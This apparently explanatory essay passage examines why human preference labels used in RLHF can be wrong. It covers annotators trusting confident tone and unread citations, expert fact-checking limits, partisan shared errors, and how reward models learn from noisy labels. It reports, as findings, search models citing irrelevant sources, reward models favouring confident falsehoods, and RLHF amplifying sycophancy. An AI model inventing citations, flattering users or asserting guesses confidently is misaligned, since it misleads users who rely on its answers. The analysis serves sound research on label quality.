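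The authors' checks are not a neutral standard. The authors had designed the experiment, knew what they expected to find, and were not specialists in every subject. If they spread their 300 examples evenly over the five styles, each rate is based on about 60 answers. The difference between 12.5% and 24.6% would then be roughly seven errors versus fifteen, which could be partly due to chance. The gap between annotators and authors is too large to be explained by chance, although stricter standards may account for some of it.

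The way the researchers combined annotators' marks may also exaggerate the shortfall. In the first experiment they used each answer's most common mark, and they did something similar here. If one annotator in four looked up a fact and found it false, the other three outvoted that annotator.

Across all the answers, ratings of assertiveness and quality had a correlation of 0.68, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation between complexity and quality was 0.53. We can't tell from these correlations whether annotators like an answer because it sounds sure or whether good answers seem more sure to them. The hidden instructions help to separate these explanations, because the researchers set the tone before anyone scored the answers, and the cautious answers received the lowest scores. But the instructions also changed what the answers said. When asked how to make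 sloe gin, one model with the cautious instruction replied that it did not know much about it and offered to explain ordinary gin instead, so a user could reasonably prefer another answer because it gave a recipe.

The cautious answers were also shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong. Their lower error rate does not show that each claim was more reliable.

The study used 2023 models, so its error rates are a poor guide to models in 2026. But better models would not necessarily stop annotators from trusting a confident tone. If errors became rarer, annotators might even have less reason to check claims. Developers who train on such judgements may reward confidence along with quality.

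### Citations that nobody opens

Citations could help people check an answer, but only if they read the sources. Anthropic's annotators often preferred replies with dead links, and a much larger set of judgements suggests that working links may also persuade people even when they don't support the text beside them.

Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, collected 12,652 votes on a public website where people put a question to two unnamed models with web search and chose the better answer. The voters were judging answers to their own questions, so they had a reason to care about accuracy that paid annotators often lack. The researchers added features of the answers to the Bradley–Terry model:

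$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r_A - r_B + \beta(x_A - x_B)\big)$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the general strengths of the two models, $x$ is a feature such as the number of citations, and $\beta$ measures how strongly voters' choices are associated with that feature. For the number of citations, $\beta$ was 0.209, so one extra unit on the researchers' normalised scale is associated with a rise in a response's chance of winning from 50% to about 55% in an otherwise even contest. For length, $\beta$ was 0.334, which corresponds to a rise to about 58%. The coefficient for length was less than half as large on simple factual questions, where people apparently prefer shorter answers.

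The researchers had a language model split the answers in about 800 conversations into claims and check each claim against the page it cited. The number of citations that supported their claims had a coefficient of 0.29, almost the same as the 0.27 for the number of irrelevant citations. The number of citations that contradicted their claims had no significant effect.

Few voters could have recognised the irrelevant citations without opening them. When the researchers inspected the citations, they found that models had invented connections between a source and a claim, cited pages on loosely related topics, or gone slightly beyond what a source said.

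Miroyan and colleagues stress that their analysis is correlational. An answer with many citations, relevant or not, may be better in ways the analysis does not capture, and the language model that judged the citations could be wrong. Voters also slightly favoured answers that cited technical sites, community blogs and social media, and slightly disfavoured those that cited Wikipedia. The researchers suggest that Wikipedia articles are often too broad for the question or too old for questions about current events. Voters may therefore notice whether a source fits their question, which is different from noticing whether it supports a particular claim.

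### Whether experts do better

A developer could respond by hiring people who know the subject. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested specialists in favourable conditions. They were PhD students who had published as first authors in fields such as control theory and public health, and they judged deep research reports, which are long technical documents that AI systems compile from many sources. Each student proposed six research questions in their own area and chose the three resulting reports they felt most confident judging. The students knew that hidden tests would decide whether they received full pay.

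The researchers selected about 40 claims from each report, favouring those that were important to its argument or that an automatic checker had flagged. Among them they hid claims with known answers. The true ones cited their source and said something narrow, such as a particular statistic. The researchers made the false ones by altering genuine sentences, such as by reversing cause and effect, dropping a qualification or attributing a finding to the wrong paper. They aimed for four false claims for every true one. The specialists, working alone, judged 60.8% of these hidden claims correctly.

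This figure depends heavily on the proportion of planted errors. With four false claims for every true one, someone who rejected everything without reading it would score 80%. The final test set had 120 planted errors among 143 known-answer claims, so the same strategy would score 84%. The specialists scored lower because they trusted too many false claims.

The specialists missed at least a quarter of the planted errors, and probably closer to half. Their score of 60.8% is 87 correct verdicts on 143 claims, of which 23 were true and 120 contained planted errors. If they were right about every true claim, they caught 64 of the errors, or 53%. If they were wrong about every true claim, which is very unlikely, they caught 87, or 73%.

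The same experts would score higher on a more natural mix of true and false claims. Of the test claims that were not planted errors, 27% were unsupported. The experts' score on the hidden test is consistent with accepting 90% of true claims and catching 55% of false ones. At those rates, they would get about 81% right on a set with 27% false claims, if natural errors are as hard to spot as planted ones. This makes 60.8% a poor estimate of experts' accuracy in general. The share of false claims they missed is more useful, because a preference label goes wrong when an annotator accepts a plausible error.

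When Huang and colleagues later revealed the known-answer claims and how they had made them, the specialists agreed with 99.3% of the intended verdicts. They could recognise the errors when someone pointed them out, but they had lacked a reason to suspect that particular sentence among dozens of others, or the time to check it. The team's pilot had found that a single difficult claim could take hours to settle, and that annotators' attention faded over a long report.

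Expertise was narrower than job titles suggest. In the pilot, specialists in reinforcement learning for language models were slower and made more mistakes on a report about retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents before answering. When a second expert's background didn't quite fit the topic, they often deferred to the first, which raised agreement without improving accuracy.

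The specialists then judged the claims again in three rounds of auditing. In each round, they saw the verdict and reasons of an AI fact-checking system, which was stronger each time. The researchers told them that either side could be wrong, and to change their own verdict only if the system's evidence or reasoning was stronger. Their accuracy rose from 60.8% to 80.4%, then 85.3%, then 90.9%.

The first audit shows how the improvement came about. The percentages in the paper correspond to whole numbers of the 143 claims:

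| Expert's first verdict | System's verdict | Claims | Right after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 64 | 64 |
| Right | Wrong | 23 | 19 |
| Wrong | Right | 40 | 32 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 16 | 0 |

The system alone was right about 104 claims, or 73%, and the experts were right about 115 with its help, so they were not simply copying it. They usually kept a correct verdict when the system argued against it. But they corrected none of the claims that both they and the system had got wrong, so an audit of this kind removes only errors that the two do not share.

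No comparison group looked at the claims again without the system's evidence, so some of the rise could come from a second look. The last row of the table suggests that a second look alone achieved little, though those 16 claims may also have been the hardest. Becoming more suspicious in general would also have raised the experts' scores, since so many of the known-answer claims were false. Suspicion cannot explain the whole improvement, because a final score of 130 out of 143 requires the experts to have caught at least 107 of the 120 planted errors.

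The test set has only 15 reports, and since each specialist chose three, it probably represents about five people. The specialists also judged single claims, and the 944 claims in the full benchmark took more than 400 expert-hours, or about 25 minutes each. Developers who collect preference labels by the thousand would rarely pay for that much time.

The work also suggests that expert labels, which other researchers treat as correct, can contain the same plausible mistakes as anyone else's. In ExpertQA, an earlier dataset, specialists judged individual sentences from models' answers. Huang and colleagues took 30 sentences on which their best checking system disagreed with the dataset, and asked experts to judge them again without seeing either verdict. The experts sided with the system 28 times. One sentence that the original annotators had marked as definitely correct defined an in-memory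 database as one that does not save data to disk, although many do. The new experts could use search engines and language models, so their verdicts were not entirely independent of the kind of tool being tested.

### Labels without an opinion behind them

Sometimes an annotator has no impression of a claim, or forms a different one each time. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that RLHF may not reflect genuine preferences. They apply an old finding from survey research, that people asked the same political question months apart often gave almost unrelated answers. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes, which people give to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant when they have no opinion.

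The researchers looked for similar behaviour in two datasets where the same annotator had rated identical or similar items. In PRISM, people score chatbots' replies on a 100-point scale. One annotator saw a chatbot answer "Hello" with a standard greeting three times, and scored the replies 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, people rate how harmful a request is. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and 0 to a reworded request for much the same thing. For pairs of requests that the researchers judged equivalent, the same person's ratings differed by more than 15 points 29% of the time.

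Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in PRISM where an annotator had rated identical exchanges at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as "constructed preferences", which annotators formed on the spot from whatever consideration came to mind. Four looked like misreadings of the task, and one like a genuine but unsettled view. Because the researchers picked these cases for their inconsistency, the proportions do not show how common non-attitudes are in the whole dataset. The researchers also considered the content of the exchange when classifying each case, since a greeting, for example, gives people little to have an opinion about.

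Inconsistent annotators affected the overall results. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of annotators rated requests as about 13 points more harmful than the less consistent half. Removing the least consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of requests. The researchers conclude that current practice treats noise as a record of human values. But consistent annotators do not necessarily have good judgement. An annotator who rated every request 100 would be perfectly consistent and would raise the average. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent annotators would improve a reward model.

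These data concern harm and values, not facts, so the percentages do not apply to factual labels, though the underlying problem probably does. An annotator who does not know which of two doses of lisinopril is right must still pick an answer, and may pick differently next week. Asking the same question twice would reveal this random error but not the shared error of always believing the more confident answer, because annotators with that habit are consistent.

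### Annotators who may not skip

Annotators could avoid some guesses by declining to judge what they cannot check. In December 2024, Google reportedly withdrew this option from Gemini annotators at GlobalLogic, an outsourcing company owned by Hitachi. Under the old rule, quoted by Engadget, they were to skip a task if they lacked "critical expertise (e.g. coding, math)".

Techzine's *Google's Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses*, which relies on the same TechCrunch report as Engadget, gives the example of a specialised cardiology question that a contractor with no scientific background could previously have skipped. After the change, contractors could skip a task only if the prompt or answer was missing, or if the content was harmful in a way that required special consent forms.

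One contractor objected that skipping was meant to improve accuracy by passing the item to someone better qualified. The DeepFact pilot supports this objection, since accuracy fell there even when specialists moved to a neighbouring topic, and an annotator with no scientific training is much less prepared to judge claims about cardiology. Annotators may also have less time than before. casilli.fr's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (2025) reprints a Guardian passage in which ten of Google's AI trainers describe increasingly tight deadlines. All ten said they had become disillusioned with the job, so their experience may not be typical.

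Google denied that the ratings directly affect its algorithms and told Engadget that, taken together, they help it measure how well its systems are working. It also pointed to FACTS Grounding, a benchmark released that week, which tests whether answers are accurate to the material supplied with the question.

Google's point that people can judge formatting without knowing the subject is reasonable only if annotators can judge the parts they understand separately from the rest. Hosking and colleagues' annotators could not do so reliably, even with written instructions to judge each error on its own. Most annotators trust a confident tone, so aggregating their ratings would not remove its influence. FACTS Grounding does not solve this problem for a cardiology question that arrives with no source text.

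## How annotators judge disputed news

Annotators probably care more about the answer to a disputed news question than about a fact they have never encountered, such as how long the transatlantic telegraph cable worked. An annotator judging an answer about whether an election was stolen or where COVID-19 came from often already has an opinion, and knows which newspapers or broadcasters they would trust to confirm it. Other people with the same politics may share that opinion and trust the same outlets, so their errors tend to go in the same direction.

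Most of the evidence on how annotators judge disputed news comes from research on news, not on preference labelling. In the studies below, people judged politicians' statements or news articles rather than choosing between two answers from a language model.

### Errors that groups share

Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues (2021), in *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments*, describe a person's rating of an article as a sum of three parts:

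$$\text{judgement} = \text{truth} + \text{group offset} + \text{individual noise}$$

Truth is the rating the article deserves, which nobody can observe directly. The group offset is the difference between that rating and the average rating in the annotator's group. Individual noise is everything that makes one annotator's rating differ from the group average, such as tiredness or distraction.

Suppose an article deserves 6 on a scale where 7 means extremely misleading. The average liberal would give it 6.5 and the average conservative 4.5, and individual ratings typically differ from their group's average by 2 points. If 100 people from each group rate the article, random error typically shifts each group's average by only 0.2 points. The two averages will be close to 6.5 and 4.5, and hiring another thousand people would bring them closer to those values rather than to 6.

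Annotators who don't know the facts can also share a bias, as when most of them trust a confident tone. When the facts are disputed, different groups of annotators have different biases, so the labels depend on the mix of people the developer hires.

Resnick and colleagues found signs of such offsets in their own data. The average ratings of two randomly chosen panels of 18 annotators had a correlation of 0.94, compared with 0.88 for a panel of 18 liberals and a panel of 18 conservatives. The researchers could not tell how much of the difference came from political bias and how much from differences in expertise. An annotator who has read only outlets that repeat a false claim may be reasoning sensibly from what they have read.

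### Reading a statement and believing it

Partisans might disagree about a political text because they understand it differently. Van der Velden, Loecherbach and colleagues (2025), in *Whose truth is it anyway?*, tested this in the Netherlands in May 2022 and in the United States in January 2023, with 2,000 people in each country. Participants read sentences on four political issues. They said whether each sentence described the party as in favour, against or taking no stance, or that they didn't know.

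The researchers randomly varied whether each sentence stated a position, such as that immigration "should be made more difficult", or only raised the subject, such as that many immigrants "are crossing our borders". They also randomly varied whether the sentence named the party or called it "X".

When the sentence stated a position, people in both countries almost always identified it correctly. The researchers measured ideological distance as the gap between a participant's place on an 11-point left–right scale and the party's. In the Netherlands, each extra point of distance changed the chance of a correct answer by about 0.2 percentage points, so the maximum distance of ten points would change it by only about two percentage points. Distance had no effect in the United States. Three other measures of political bias gave the same null result.

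The vague sentences produced more errors. Under the strict definition, the only correct answer was "no stance", but most people read a position into the sentence. Distance from the party made a difference of about ten percentage points in the Netherlands under this definition, and about five points in the United States under a more lenient definition that the researchers added after registering their plan. The paper is inconsistent about the direction of these effects. Political knowledge also had mixed effects, which differed between the countries. These results do not fully support the abstract's claim that ideology and knowledge can interfere with annotators' judgement.

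Hiding the party's name did not change the influence of ideology in either country. In an exploratory analysis, it did reduce the share of people who read a position into vague sentences, from 85% to 80%. Van der Velden and colleagues had reason to expect a larger effect, because Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer had found in Austria that party names influenced how people coded the same sentence.

The experiment tested whether people could identify a party's position, not whether they thought its claims were true. The position is usually in the sentence, so a Democrat and a Republican can agree that a senator said crime had doubled while disagreeing about whether it had. Given the null result for clear sentences, misreading probably doesn't explain such disagreements, but the experiment doesn't show how politics affects judgements of truth.

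### Party, opinions and liking the speaker

Roitero, Soprano and colleagues (2020), in *Can The Crowd Identify Misinformation Objectively?*, had about 600 US annotators rate how true politicians' statements were. The statements came from two fact-checking services, with 120 by US politicians from PolitiFact and 60 by Australian politicians from RMIT ABC Fact Check. Annotators saw each statement with the speaker's name and the year, and gave a web link as evidence for their rating. The researchers supplied a search engine that left out the fact-checkers' own pages. Ten people judged each statement on each of three rating scales.

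Individual annotators agreed only slightly more than chance, with a Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to Cohen's kappa, between 0.07 and 0.13. The averages of ten ratings were much more informative. When the researchers merged PolitiFact's six levels of truth into two, the truer statements scored clearly higher on average than the falser ones. But some statements still got the wrong rating, and annotators could hardly distinguish ordinary false statements from those PolitiFact considers outrageous.

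Annotators' political views affected their accuracy. The researchers gave each person a discernment score, which is higher for those who rate true statements higher and false ones lower than other annotators do. On average, liberals scored 0.45 points higher than conservatives, about a third of the typical spread within each group. Opponents of a wall on the US–Mexico border also scored higher than supporters, but scores did not differ significantly by party identification.

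*In Crowd Veritas* (Soprano, 2023), a doctoral thesis, describes a further attempt to find out which annotators make which mistakes. In an earlier dataset, Republican and very conservative annotators had overrated the truth of statements more than other annotators had, apparently most of all when the statements came from Republicans. To follow this up, the researchers registered their hypotheses and collected new ratings from 302 people.

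The new data did not confirm the pattern. An annotator's party had no significant effect on how far they overrated or underrated statements, and annotators did not significantly favour statements from their own side. They did rate statements as truer when they liked the speaker, with a correlation of 0.25. They also overrated the truth of statements by an average of 0.33 on a scale from −1 to 1, and the more confident annotators were less accurate.

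These results are easier to reconcile if party is only a rough guide to what annotators believe. In Soprano's new sample, 53% of people called themselves Democrats and 53% supported the border wall. Roitero and colleagues cite a 2019 Pew survey in which 93% of Democrats and people leaning Democratic opposed it. If the Democrats in the new sample had answered like those in the survey, support could not have passed 51%, even if every other annotator had favoured the wall. Either many of these Democrats had unusual views or some people answered carelessly. In either case, the party question would be a poor way to detect political bias.

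Whether partisan bias shows up also depends on how accuracy is measured. Suppose a partisan rates every statement from their own side one point too high and every statement from the other side one point too low. Their average error is zero. Their discernment score may also look normal, because Roitero and colleagues chose equal numbers of statements from each party at each level of truth. Soprano's test for favouring one's own side could have detected this pattern but did not. Its p-value of 0.11 doesn't rule out a modest effect, and Roitero, Soprano and colleagues (2021), in *Can the Crowd Judge Truthfulness?*, summarise their group's earlier work as showing that annotators are more tolerant of statements from their own party.

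The result about liking the speaker is the most suggestive, since a Republican may dislike a particular Republican senator. But annotators may also have liked a speaker because the statement seemed true. The studies suggest that people's opinions of an issue, and perhaps of the speaker, influence their ratings more than party membership does. A developer who recruits equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans may therefore still get a pool that favours one side of a particular dispute.

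### Asking annotators to search

If people disagree because they start with different information, looking for evidence might reduce their disagreement. Resnick and colleagues tested this with 374 online news articles, 368 of which they could analyse. In each of three conditions, 18 liberals, 18 moderates and 18 conservatives rated how misleading each article was. Annotators in the first condition only read the article. Those in the second had to search for evidence and submit the best link they found. Those in the third did not search, but reviewed up to four of the submitted links, including the most popular links among liberals, moderates and conservatives.

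Four journalists also searched for evidence and rated the articles. To compare panels of annotators with panels of journalists, the researchers measured how well each panel's average rating predicted the ratings of a journalist outside the panel. A single journalist's ratings had an average correlation of 0.65 with another's, and the average rating of a panel of three had a correlation of 0.73 with the fourth journalist's.

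| | Read only | Own search | Others' links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between liberals and conservatives, all articles | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| The same, political articles supplied by Facebook | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Annotators needed to match one journalist | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Annotators needed to match two journalists | More than 54 | 8 | 14 |
| Annotators needed to match three journalists | More than 54 | 16 | More than 54 |

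Partisan disagreement fell both when annotators searched for evidence separately and when they all reviewed the same links. Liberals and conservatives agreed most when they reviewed the same links, but panels predicted journalists' ratings better when annotators had searched separately. Resnick and colleagues suspect that the shared links led annotators into the same mistakes. A developer who gives every annotator the same evidence could also get more agreement but less accurate labels, and mistake the agreement for accuracy.

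The claim that 16 annotators can beat three journalists means that they better predict what a fourth journalist will say, not that they are more often right. The result is also close. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the articles, 18 annotators who had searched beat three journalists in only about two thirds of the samples, although all 54 did so in 97%. On the political articles, even all 54 did not beat three journalists, but the researchers had only 109 such articles and consider this finding uncertain.

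Journalists' ratings may not be a neutral standard for disputed news. Seven liberals who had searched could match three journalists, but 18 conservatives could not match two. The researchers say they cannot tell from their data whether liberals were closer to the truth or shared a political leaning with the journalists. If they shared a leaning, some of the improvement from searching could be a move towards it.

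The searchers may also have been more diligent to begin with. Of the people assigned to search, 28% passed the qualification stage, compared with 41% of those who only had to read, because more of the searchers dropped out or failed a quiz on their longer instructions.

### When searching makes things worse

In *Online Searches to Evaluate Misinformation Can Increase its Perceived Veracity*, Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) found across five experiments that people who searched online to evaluate false news articles became about 20% more likely to believe them. The researchers used a browser extension to record what people saw, and found that the effect was concentrated among those whose search engines returned low-quality information. They call a subject on which the available corroboration comes from unreliable sources a data void. An annotator who searches conscientiously on such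 a subject can find more support for a false claim.

Averaging many people's ratings cannot fully explain why Resnick and colleagues found the opposite. Even a single annotator's ratings correlated more strongly with a journalist's when the annotator had searched (0.52) than when they had only read the article (0.46).

The two teams also measured different things, which could explain part of the gap. Correlation shows whether annotators put the articles in roughly the right order, and it doesn't change if everyone becomes more trusting by the same amount. Suppose annotators rate how misleading two articles are, giving a true one 3 and a false one 5, and after searching they give them 1 and 4. They now distinguish the articles more clearly, but they also find the false one more believable. Aslett and colleagues found that searching raised belief in true stories from low-quality sources, though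 their evidence on true stories from mainstream outlets was inconsistent. But a general rise in trust cannot explain everything Resnick and colleagues saw, because annotators who did research also agreed more often that certain articles were extremely misleading.

The choice of articles probably matters more. Resnick and colleagues took about half of theirs from articles that Facebook's systems had flagged for possible fact-checking. The rest were the most popular stories of the day from several kinds of outlet, including mainstream and low-quality ones. Research did little to reduce partisan disagreement on those popular stories, where the correlation between liberals' and conservatives' judgements was 0.83 without research, 0.83 with a search and 0.85 with shared links. The benefit of searching therefore varied widely even within one study.

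Timing may also help explain the difference. Resnick and colleagues' annotators judged articles weeks or months after publication, when other outlets and fact-checkers had had time to respond. Godel and colleagues, whose team shared several members with Aslett's, had people judge articles within three days. Majorities of 25 people matched the journalists' majority verdict 62% of the time, compared with 69% for a single journalist. Resnick and colleagues point out that a difference of this size could easily be due to chance, and that the studies scored journalists differently. They still consider early judgements a likely weakness of crowds. Waiting would not fill every data void, though, because reputable outlets may never rebut an obscure false story.

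The shared links in Resnick and colleagues' experiment gave annotators some protection against a single bad search, since they were the most popular links among several groups. The annotators in Roitero and colleagues' 2020 study had less protection because they searched alone, and they cited Wikipedia and YouTube most often. The results suggest that telling annotators to search is useful when good evidence is easy to find, but risky for new or obscure claims. Debate between two models is one proposal for showing annotators the best evidence for each side.

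### From news ratings to preference labels

Shared beliefs should influence preference labels too, but news studies are a poor guide to how much. Those studies asked people only whether news was true or misleading. An annotator comparing two answers from a language model also considers length, tone and usefulness, so a disputed fact might matter less. But it might matter more if annotators who think an answer repeats the other side's propaganda come to dislike everything else about it.

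An annotator who overrates every claim by the same amount still prefers the same answer. But suppose one answer says a laboratory leak caused the COVID-19 pandemic and the other says it did not. Anything that makes the annotator more confident in the leak theory raises their rating of the first answer and lowers their rating of the second, so a search that ends in a data void can reverse the label.

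A language model's answer also doesn't come from a politician, so annotators cannot like or dislike the speaker in the same way. They may react instead to the outlets the answer cites, or to what they have heard about the company that made the model. None of these studies tested whether they do.

News researchers also collect far more judgements per item than developers usually do. Resnick and colleagues paid $1 for each rating that involved research, so a panel of 16 cost $16 per article. OpenAI collected only one label for most of its InstructGPT comparisons. A single label contains the annotator's full random error as well as their group's systematic bias.

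An "I can't tell" option would help only if annotators used it. Resnick and colleagues let people say they lacked the information to judge an article, but annotators chose this less than 3% of the time in every condition. One of the four journalists chose it for 54 articles, or about 15%.

### One story on three dates

A label can also become wrong after the annotator submits it. In an invented example, an explosion destroys a fuel depot near a disputed border on 4 March. That evening, an annotator sees two answers to the question "What caused the depot explosion?" According to answer C, the cause is unknown and each government blames the other for a drone strike. According to answer D, fuel vapour leaked from a faulty valve. The only support for D is an anonymous post, so the annotator prefers C, as any careful person probably would.

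In a preliminary report on 18 March, safety inspectors say they found a broken valve and no trace of a drone. One government rejects the report, and broadcasters that support that government keep describing a drone strike. An annotator who trusts the inspectors now leans towards D, while one who follows those broadcasters still prefers C. The claim about the valve has become contested, and new labels depend partly on which annotators receive the question.

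On 12 November, a full inquiry confirms that the valve failed, and both governments accept its findings. D is now correct, and C's statement that the cause is unknown is false. But the dataset still contains the label from 4 March, which records C as better. The annotator made no mistake, so checking their work against the evidence available that evening would not reveal a problem.

If the developer stores only the question, the two answers and the choice, a reward model could learn from the label that an answer should not assert an unconfirmed cause, which is still good advice in November. It could also learn that nobody knows what caused this explosion, which is now false. The stored text doesn't distinguish these lessons, but recording the date and the evidence available to the annotator would.

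In a 2021 study, Roitero and colleagues had annotators judge the truth of 60 statements about COVID-19 from PolitiFact, made between February and early April 2020. They then repeated the task three times over four months, with both new and returning annotators. Time had a major effect on the quality of judgements in both groups, and Soprano's thesis, which includes this work, describes the change as an improvement. However, the researchers measured quality against PolitiFact's verdicts, and annotators may have agreed with those more often partly because news coverage had spread them. Gold labels can also go out of date, and an annotator who knows about newer evidence will then look less accurate.

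A developer could wait until November to collect labels about the depot. Annotators would then prefer D, and the reward model would learn the right cause. But the question would be worded exactly as it was on 4 March, so without a date, the same label would also reward a confident explanation over an admission of ignorance.

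## What a reward model learns from unreliable labels

A reward model learns only from annotators' choices, so it has no way to distinguish mistaken labels from correct ones. Random mistakes make the learned ranking of two answers less certain. If annotators tend to make the same mistake, the model can learn the reverse ranking.

### Errors that cancel out

Suppose annotators prefer the true answer in a pair with probability $p$, and a software fault then swaps a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels at random. The true answer now wins with probability

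$$p' = (1-\varepsilon)p + \varepsilon(1-p) = \tfrac12 + (1-2\varepsilon)\left(p-\tfrac12\right)$$

If the true answer would win $p$ = 80% of comparisons without the fault, and the fault swaps 30% of the labels, the true answer wins 62%. The Bradley–Terry reward gap shrinks from 1.39 to 0.49, but the true answer stays ahead as long as the fault swaps fewer than half the labels. The developer needs about nine times as many labels to establish the smaller lead with the same confidence.

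Wu's *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) tested how real reward models respond to wrong labels by swapping up to half the labels in Anthropic's 2022 dataset. For a model with 86 million parameters, the average reward gap between preferred and rejected answers halved when 16% of labels were swapped. For a model with 2 billion parameters, it halved at 33%. Accuracy at picking the preferred answer was much less sensitive, falling by only 0.9 percentage points when 10% of labels were swapped. A developer who monitors only accuracy could therefore miss a lot of label noise.

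*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports a similar gradual decline. The researchers replaced labels with random ones, about half of which were still right by chance. Average accuracy on RewardBench, a test for reward models, was 80% with a quarter of the labels randomised and 72% with three quarters randomised. It fell to roughly chance only when every label was random.

Random error can do some harm, though. When Wu swapped half the labels, which removes all information about preference, the reward model still tended to score longer answers higher. The correlation between score and length rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.39.

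It also matters which labels are wrong. Wu swapped 30% of the labels in two other ways, choosing the pairs with either the largest or the smallest reward gaps. Most of the signal remained when the errors were on the clearest pairs, but errors on the closest pairs nearly destroyed it. In the second case the smaller model reversed its preference on 40% of pairs, almost as many as when half of all labels were wrong (44%). Unverifiable facts may often produce close pairs, since two sentences that differ only in a date look equally good to someone who doesn't know the date.

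### A confident falsehood

Suppose annotators compare a true but hedged answer about the telegraph cable with the false, confident story about the storm. Each annotator notices the falsehood with probability $d$ and then picks the true answer. An annotator who doesn't notice it picks the confident answer with probability $q$. The false answer therefore wins with probability

$$(1-d)\,q$$

If annotators notice the falsehood 20% of the time and otherwise favour the confident false answer 80% of the time, that answer wins 64% of comparisons. The reward model scores it 0.58 higher than the alternative.

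A developer might ask several people to label each pair and keep the majority's choice. The table compares this case with one in which annotators who miss the falsehood choose at random ($q = 0.5$). In both cases, the annotators judge independently.

| Annotators per pair | False answer wins if $q=0.8$ | False answer wins if $q=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 40% |
| 5 | 75% | 32% |
| 25 | 93% | 15% |
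| 101 | 99.8% | 2% |

Majority voting helps when annotators guess at random but does harm when they share a preference for confident answers, as Condorcet's theorem predicts. If the developer trains on the majority choices of five annotators, the false answer's lead in reward grows from 0.58 to about 1.1.

The true answer comes out ahead only if $(1-d)q$ is below one half, which means

$$d > 1-\frac{1}{2q}$$

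When $q$ is 0.8, annotators must notice the falsehood more than 37.5% of the time. Even if everyone who missed it chose the confident answer, noticing it more than 50% of the time would be enough.

Some of the evidence on annotators suggests that these numbers are realistic. Hosking and colleagues marked factual errors in about five times as many answers as their annotators did. The specialists in the DeepFact study had much more time per claim and caught at least 53% of planted errors. Catching that many would reduce the false answer's share to 38% or less and put the true answer first.

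How strongly annotators prefer confidence is harder to estimate. If the preference only matched the effect of one extra unit of length in the Search Arena votes, $q$ would be about 0.58 and annotators would need to notice just 14% of falsehoods. A longer, more confident answer with more citations than its rival could have a larger advantage, but nobody has measured $q$ for such answers.

The formula also assumes that annotators always reject a falsehood they notice. Under instructions that put helpfulness first, some might knowingly choose the fuller answer. If annotators who notice the falsehood still choose that answer a quarter of the time, the detection rate needed to reverse the ranking rises from 37.5% to about 55%.

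These labels still contain some information about truth. If two answers sound equally confident, and annotators who miss the falsehood choose at random, the true one is chosen 60% of the time, a reward gap of 0.41. If both answers are true and only one sounds confident, that one is chosen 80% of the time, a gap of 1.39. A reward model that could recognise both qualities would learn to reward truth, but would reward confidence more than three times as much. The labels would help a policy that can give a true answer confidently, but would do harm when the policy is unsure, because they favour a confident guess over an honest admission of uncertainty.

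Confidence is only one possible source of shared error. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses a bias towards answers that agree with the user, and finds that in an idealised reward model the direction of the bias determines which kind of answer scores higher. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers whether working conditions could distort annotators' judgements by changing their state as they label. For example, if a long shift made everyone less willing to check facts, hiring more people for the same shift would not help.

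### One claim, two pools of annotators

Suppose one answer asserts a contested claim X and the other denies it. Of the annotators, 60% belong to a group that prefers the assertion nine times in ten, and 40% to a group that prefers it two times in ten. Overall, the assertion wins

$$0.6\times0.9 + 0.4\times0.2 = 62\%$$

of comparisons, and the reward model gives it a lead of 0.49. If the developer recruits the same groups in the opposite proportions, the assertion wins 48% of the time and trails by 0.08. The evidence about X is the same in both cases, but recruitment has decided which answer earns more.

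Even with equal numbers hired from each group, the assertion would win 55% of the time, because the group that favours it is more united than the group that opposes it. It would win more than half the time whenever the group that favours it made up more than about 43% of the pool.

Random swaps also reduced an 80% preference for a true answer to 62%. Unless the developer records who gave each label, a sound preference with noisy labels produces the same data as a dispute between two groups with firm views.

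### Hidden context

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects annotators' choices but does not reach the reward model, such as their political group, the instructions they followed or the date.

They write $u(a,z)$ for the value of answer $a$ to an annotator in context $z$. This value is the answer's average value plus a deviation caused by the context. If the deviations are independent and have the same distribution for every answer, the reward model normally ranks answers by average value. This generalises the case in which random errors cancel. The condition fails for the story about the storm, because the errors systematically favour the confident answer. It also fails for claim X, because annotators who overvalue the assertion undervalue the denial.

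Without that condition, the reward model ranks answers by their Borda count, a quantity from voting theory:

$$BC(a)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal A|}\sum_{b\in\mathcal A}P(a\succ b)$$

Here $\mathcal A$ is the set of possible answers, so the Borda count is an answer's average chance of being preferred to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove the result for a reward model that can give each answer any score and is trained on unlimited comparisons spread evenly over all pairs.

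With two answers, the Borda count favours whichever wins more often. With three, the result can be less obvious. Suppose the policy can assert X, deny X or report that sources disagree. Sixty per cent of annotators prefer the assertion, then the report, then the denial. The other 40% prefer the report, then the denial, then the assertion.

| | Against assertion | Against report | Against denial | Average |
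|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assertion wins | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Report wins | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Denial wins | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The report gets the highest reward, although most annotators prefer the assertion to it. The Bradley–Terry model fitted to these rates predicts that the report beats the assertion 58% of the time, but the real rate is 40%. If the policy never produced the denial, the assertion would get the highest reward. The ranking of two answers can therefore depend on what else the policy wrote.

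The Borda count can also give annotators a reason to misreport their preferences, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. If the majority in this example pretended to prefer the denial to the report, the report's average would fall to 40% and the assertion would win with 60%. Annotators who see one pair at a time would need to know a lot about the others to plan this, but an organised group might manage it.

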